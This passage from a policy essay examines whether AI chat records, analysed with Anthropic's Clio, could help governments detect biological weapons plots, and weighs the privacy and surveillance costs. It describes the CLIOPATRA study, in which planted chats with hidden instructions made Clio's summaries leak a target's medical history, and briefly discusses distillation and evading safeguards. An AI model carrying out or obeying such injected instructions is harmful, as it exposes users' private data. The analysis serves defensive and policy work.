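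A developer can improve its chances by first selecting conversations on one subject. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic had Claude pick out conversations about politics and ran Clio on those. It could do the same with conversations that its biology classifier has flagged. This would show far more clearly what the flagged users want, but a plot involving one or two people would still not appear in the results.

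Developers can publish figures for rare misuse. According to Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), requests that broke its election rules made up about 0.002% of conversations, or five in 250,000. With so few cases, chance alone could easily double or halve the figure from one week to the next. A government would need a much larger sample before treating a change as a trend.

The summaries can also mislead. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that they sometimes "assume the worst" and overstate safety problems, partly because Anthropic's instructions encourage Claude to describe harmful behaviour clearly. A group labelled as people seeking poisons might consist mostly of crime writers, and an official who saw only the label could not check.

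Clio's privacy protections may also be weaker than they look. For *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) built a local copy of Clio and filled it with real public chats and invented medical ones. They then planted chats that resembled a target's and contained hidden instructions to reveal the target's illness in the summary. Knowing only the target's age, gender and one symptom, they extracted the medical history from up to 65% of the target chats, with almost no wrong answers.

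Anthropic considers an attack of this kind possible but extremely difficult in practice. An outsider would not know a study's research question or when its conversations were collected, and the planted chats would have to be selected in random sampling and get past human review. Anthropic also hired privacy researchers at Imperial College London, who spent two weeks trying to identify users from published results and failed.

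That defence would be much weaker if an intelligence agency commissioned the study. The agency would know the question and perhaps the dates, and could easily open accounts. If it wanted to know whether a particular virologist was working on a particular virus, it could plant chats that resembled hers. Annamalai and colleagues point to systems that offer mathematical guarantees of privacy, and those would be better for statistics that go to governments. A hostile state could also plant thousands of chats to create a false alarm about a pathogen.

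Clio does not support analysis by location either, so it couldn't show that interest in a toxin was growing in one city. Anthropic leaves out location analysis to reduce the risk of misuse.

When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it turns off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to accounts. They have used it to find resellers and networks of automated accounts. In this form, Clio could help describe a research programme or even find a suspect, but without its main privacy protections.

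### Would it have helped with past attackers?

No chatbot existed when most of the best-known biological attackers were active, so any answer involves some guesswork.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 13 people by releasing the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, had money and trained scientists. In the early 1990s it tried several times to spread botulinum toxin and anthrax, apparently without hurting anybody. Its members didn't know why their biological weapons kept failing, so they would have had plenty to ask a chatbot. Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports* quotes the bioweapons expert Jens Kuhn as saying that a major problem for experienced people is often turning a virus into a weapon rather than making it. Questions about that stage are also harder to pass off as ordinary research.

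If members of Aum Shinrikyo had used a chatbot in 1993, police could have learned from the records that the cult was spraying anthrax from its building in Tokyo. Neighbours had complained about a foul smell, but officials did not realise what was causing it. By the end of 1994, police had found chemical traces of sarin near one of the cult's compounds, but they still had not raided it when the cult attacked the subway. An earlier warning would have helped only if the police had been willing to act on it.

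The anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people in the United States and sickened 17 others. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at an army laboratory, had sent them. He died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, and some of his colleagues doubted his guilt. If the FBI was right, he would have had little reason to ask a chatbot about anthrax, since he had worked on it for years and had it in his laboratory. Any questions he did ask would have looked like part of his job.

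A panel of psychiatrists and other experts later found that in 2000 he had told a counsellor about a plan to poison a young woman, yet he kept his access to anthrax. He might have told a chatbot the same thing, or more, but his employer needed that information more than an intelligence agency did.

Ricin plots are the most common of these cases and usually the least competent. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) cites a count of more than 40 plots and incidents since the late 1970s, none of which caused mass casualties. In November 2025, Indian police uncovered an alleged plot to poison water supplies and temple food. A doctor directed by an Islamic State handler had reportedly turned his flat into a laboratory and used search engines and at least one chatbot to look for ingredients and suppliers. He had not managed to make usable ricin.

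The doctor's chats might have given police an earlier lead, especially because he was looking for suppliers. But purchases can provide the same lead without anyone reading a private conversation. In 2018, German police arrested a man in Cologne who was making ricin, after a foreign intelligence service noticed his unusual online orders.

The Ohio man who sent officials a powder he called ricin is a better example of what chats can add. According to the US Department of Justice, he also sent the FBI an anonymous online tip about his own urge to kill. Investigators therefore had a warning but didn't know who had sent it. He had told ChatGPT about his threatening letters, so a report from OpenAI could have linked a confession to an account.

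These examples suggest that chat records would help most with an organised group that nobody is watching and least with an expert who already has the pathogen. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) support this view in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, arguing that groups can turn information into practical capacity by pooling skills and equipment, while insiders can get past the checks that stop other people.

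### Who would receive the information?

Which authority a developer should report to depends on what it has found. The FBI's field offices have weapons of mass destruction coordinators who work with universities, laboratories and local emergency services. These coordinators already receive reports about suspicious DNA orders, so they could compare a user's chats with what the user has tried to buy.

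| Recipient | What it could do | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| FBI coordinators | Speak to a suspect or his laboratory and open a criminal investigation | Limited reach abroad |
| Intelligence agencies | Compare a programme with intercepted messages, purchases and travel | Often can't tell the developer what they found |
| AI security institutes, such as the UK's | Test whether a way of evading one model's safeguards works on others | No police powers |
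| Foreign police | Find and question a suspect in their own country | May have to wait for the FBI to pass on the messages |
| Other developers | Look for the same person or method on their own services | Are competitors, and usually can't lawfully receive a user's messages |

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and weaknesses in their models. Developers can also contact each other directly, as Anthropic did when it told other companies about weapons developers who had been using several companies' models. Alexe proposes a separate channel for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats within the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, where technology companies already cooperate against extremists.

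These exchanges are most useful when they cover methods as well as names. For example, one company could tell the others that a reseller is sending them biology questions that the first company's model refuses. The others could then look for that traffic without seeing anyone's chats.

The FBI passed intelligence to Canadian police several weeks before they arrested a Montreal teenager on 21 August 2026 on suspicion of planning a school attack. The Daily Wire's *The Next Radical Shooter May Have An AI Assistant* reports that he allegedly used AI in the possible planning. He had not been charged when the article appeared, and it is not known whether the FBI's information came from an AI company. A delay of weeks might be acceptable if a biological plot is developing slowly, but not if the suspect already has a toxin.

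The agencies that receive these reports may not have enough specialists. Hiebert wrote in *AI Is Reviving Fears Around Bioterrorism. What’s the Real Risk?* (2025) that the FBI and CIA had lost a great deal of expertise through dismissals, and that American allies had become more reluctant to share classified information with Washington. If that is still true, a finding about a foreign laboratory could reach an agency that can't judge the science or easily ask an ally for help.

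The volume of programme reports should be manageable, though. Even if a developer found 35 new research efforts every month, that would be only 420 a year, and its own biologists could set most of them aside as ordinary science. A few trained analysts could read the rest, but they would struggle if every developer sent them every flagged account.

Giving developers feedback is harder. A developer needs to know whether its findings were useful, but an agency may be unable to say that it already knew about a laboratory, because that knowledge is secret. Without an answer, the developer may keep sending findings the agency doesn't need. A few of the developer's staff could get security clearances, and the agency could at least give each finding a simple label, such as "new and useful", "already known" or "probably harmless".

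OpenAI has shown little public sign of planning such a programme. Its *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes early-warning systems that draw on genetic sequencing and clinical, agricultural, environmental and public information. OpenAI does not list chat records among these sources, and it mentions abuse investigations only as a safeguard for its models. The proposed systems would detect a pathogen that was already spreading, whereas chats might reveal a plan beforehand, so the two approaches could complement each other.

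### Would attackers go elsewhere?

Some users already do part of their work where Claude's developer can't see it. The Yemeni group had built simulation tools that worked offline without Claude. A Chinese researcher developing software for electronic warfare ran a model on an internal network alongside Claude. A would-be attacker could also run an open-weight model privately, and its developer would not see the conversations.

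Open-weight models also keep improving, partly through distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) warns that companies have released models built this way without comparable safeguards. In its September report, Anthropic wrote that a distilled model can help with dangerous biology even if few of the copied answers were about biology. Anthropic estimates that new defences have cut the data these companies collect from Claude by 90 to 99%. This may slow the problem but won't affect models people have already downloaded.

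Chatbot records could also miss work done with specialised software. Chan and colleagues cite an assessment of 57 leading AI tools for biology, which found that 61.5% of those classed as potentially dangerous were fully open source. An expert who designs proteins with one of these tools may never need to describe the project to a chatbot.

Attackers can also divide their work between services, as the platform in the mosquito-borne virus case did. Developers usually can't show each other a user's messages, so it is hard for them to put the parts together.

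Still, state-linked scientists used resellers and false identities to get access to Claude when they could have used open-weight models. They evidently thought the better model was worth the risk. Many individuals are also simply careless. The Florida woman who called Claude her diary allegedly wrote her threats a year after OpenAI's policy of reporting users made headlines.

Driving an attacker away can also be a success. He may move to a weaker model and get worse help, or give up on chatbots and possibly the plot as well. An intelligence agency might prefer him to stay where it can watch him, but a developer shouldn't keep giving a suspected attacker useful answers just to learn more about him. The developer can leave the account open briefly at the agency's request, while its safeguards block anything dangerous.

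Publicity makes chat records less useful as an intelligence source. When Anthropic published its cases, it alerted state laboratories that it investigates accounts like theirs, so the next search may find less. That loss is probably worth accepting because the public needs to know about these investigations. But chat records are likely to be a temporary source, and governments shouldn't neglect DNA orders, inspections and other evidence that an attacker can't avoid by changing software.

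### The surveillance objection

People tell chatbots things they would not tell a friend, and an intelligence programme would give the state an interest in those conversations. Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026) notes that few rules directly govern how companies could use personal details from chats to influence people, which makes the companies' promises more important. But companies can change their promises, and governments can privately pressure companies.

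Such a programme could affect many innocent people. In its sweep, Anthropic mostly examined the work of scientists doing nothing dangerous. Their unpublished results could be commercially valuable, and if American developers passed them to an intelligence agency, foreign universities would have good reason to ban American chatbots. Other governments could demand that their own developers, whose users include many Americans, hand over users' work too.

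The programme's purpose could also expand. A system that finds virologists by reading their chats could find protesters or illegal immigrants just as easily if officials changed what they searched for. Tamkin and colleagues recognised that people could misuse a system like Clio in ways that harm civil liberties, and Anthropic limited who can use it and what data it collects.

Developers already read some chats to enforce their rules, and it would be strange to forbid them to tell anyone about an effort to make a virus more dangerous. The objection is much stronger against giving an agency direct access to chats or letting it choose whom the developer searches for. It would also apply to any arrangement that let police avoid the rules on reverse warrants.

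A law should limit the programme to serious biological threats and forbid agencies to use its findings for immigration, tax or minor criminal cases. The developer should choose its own searches, have a biologist review the results, and send a description of the work, leaving out names unless the recipient needs them to prevent harm. Its staff should not use this programme to pass on unrelated secrets they come across, such as the Russian login details. The recipient should delete findings that prove harmless.

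Outside auditors should check that the developer and the agencies follow these rules. They would need to see a sample of the original chats, because a summary can make an ordinary project sound sinister. They should also test whether the privacy protections would hold against an agency that helped design the study, not just against an outsider who has read the published results.

Outside researchers could produce and publish many of the statistics. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR each studied their own questions using about 250,000 conversations. They saw only grouped results, and Anthropic altered or removed less than 5% of the categories, including some that described ways round its safeguards. Biosecurity researchers could use the same arrangement to study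 demand for dangerous knowledge. The pilot was slow and took a lot of staff time, so the arrangement would suit an annual survey better than an urgent warning.

Each developer should also publish how many sweeps it ran, how many research efforts it examined, how many findings it gave to governments, and how many of those identified a person. It could report small numbers as ranges to avoid exposing an investigation. If a developer examined 35 research efforts one year and 5,000 the next, legislators would have reason to ask what had changed.
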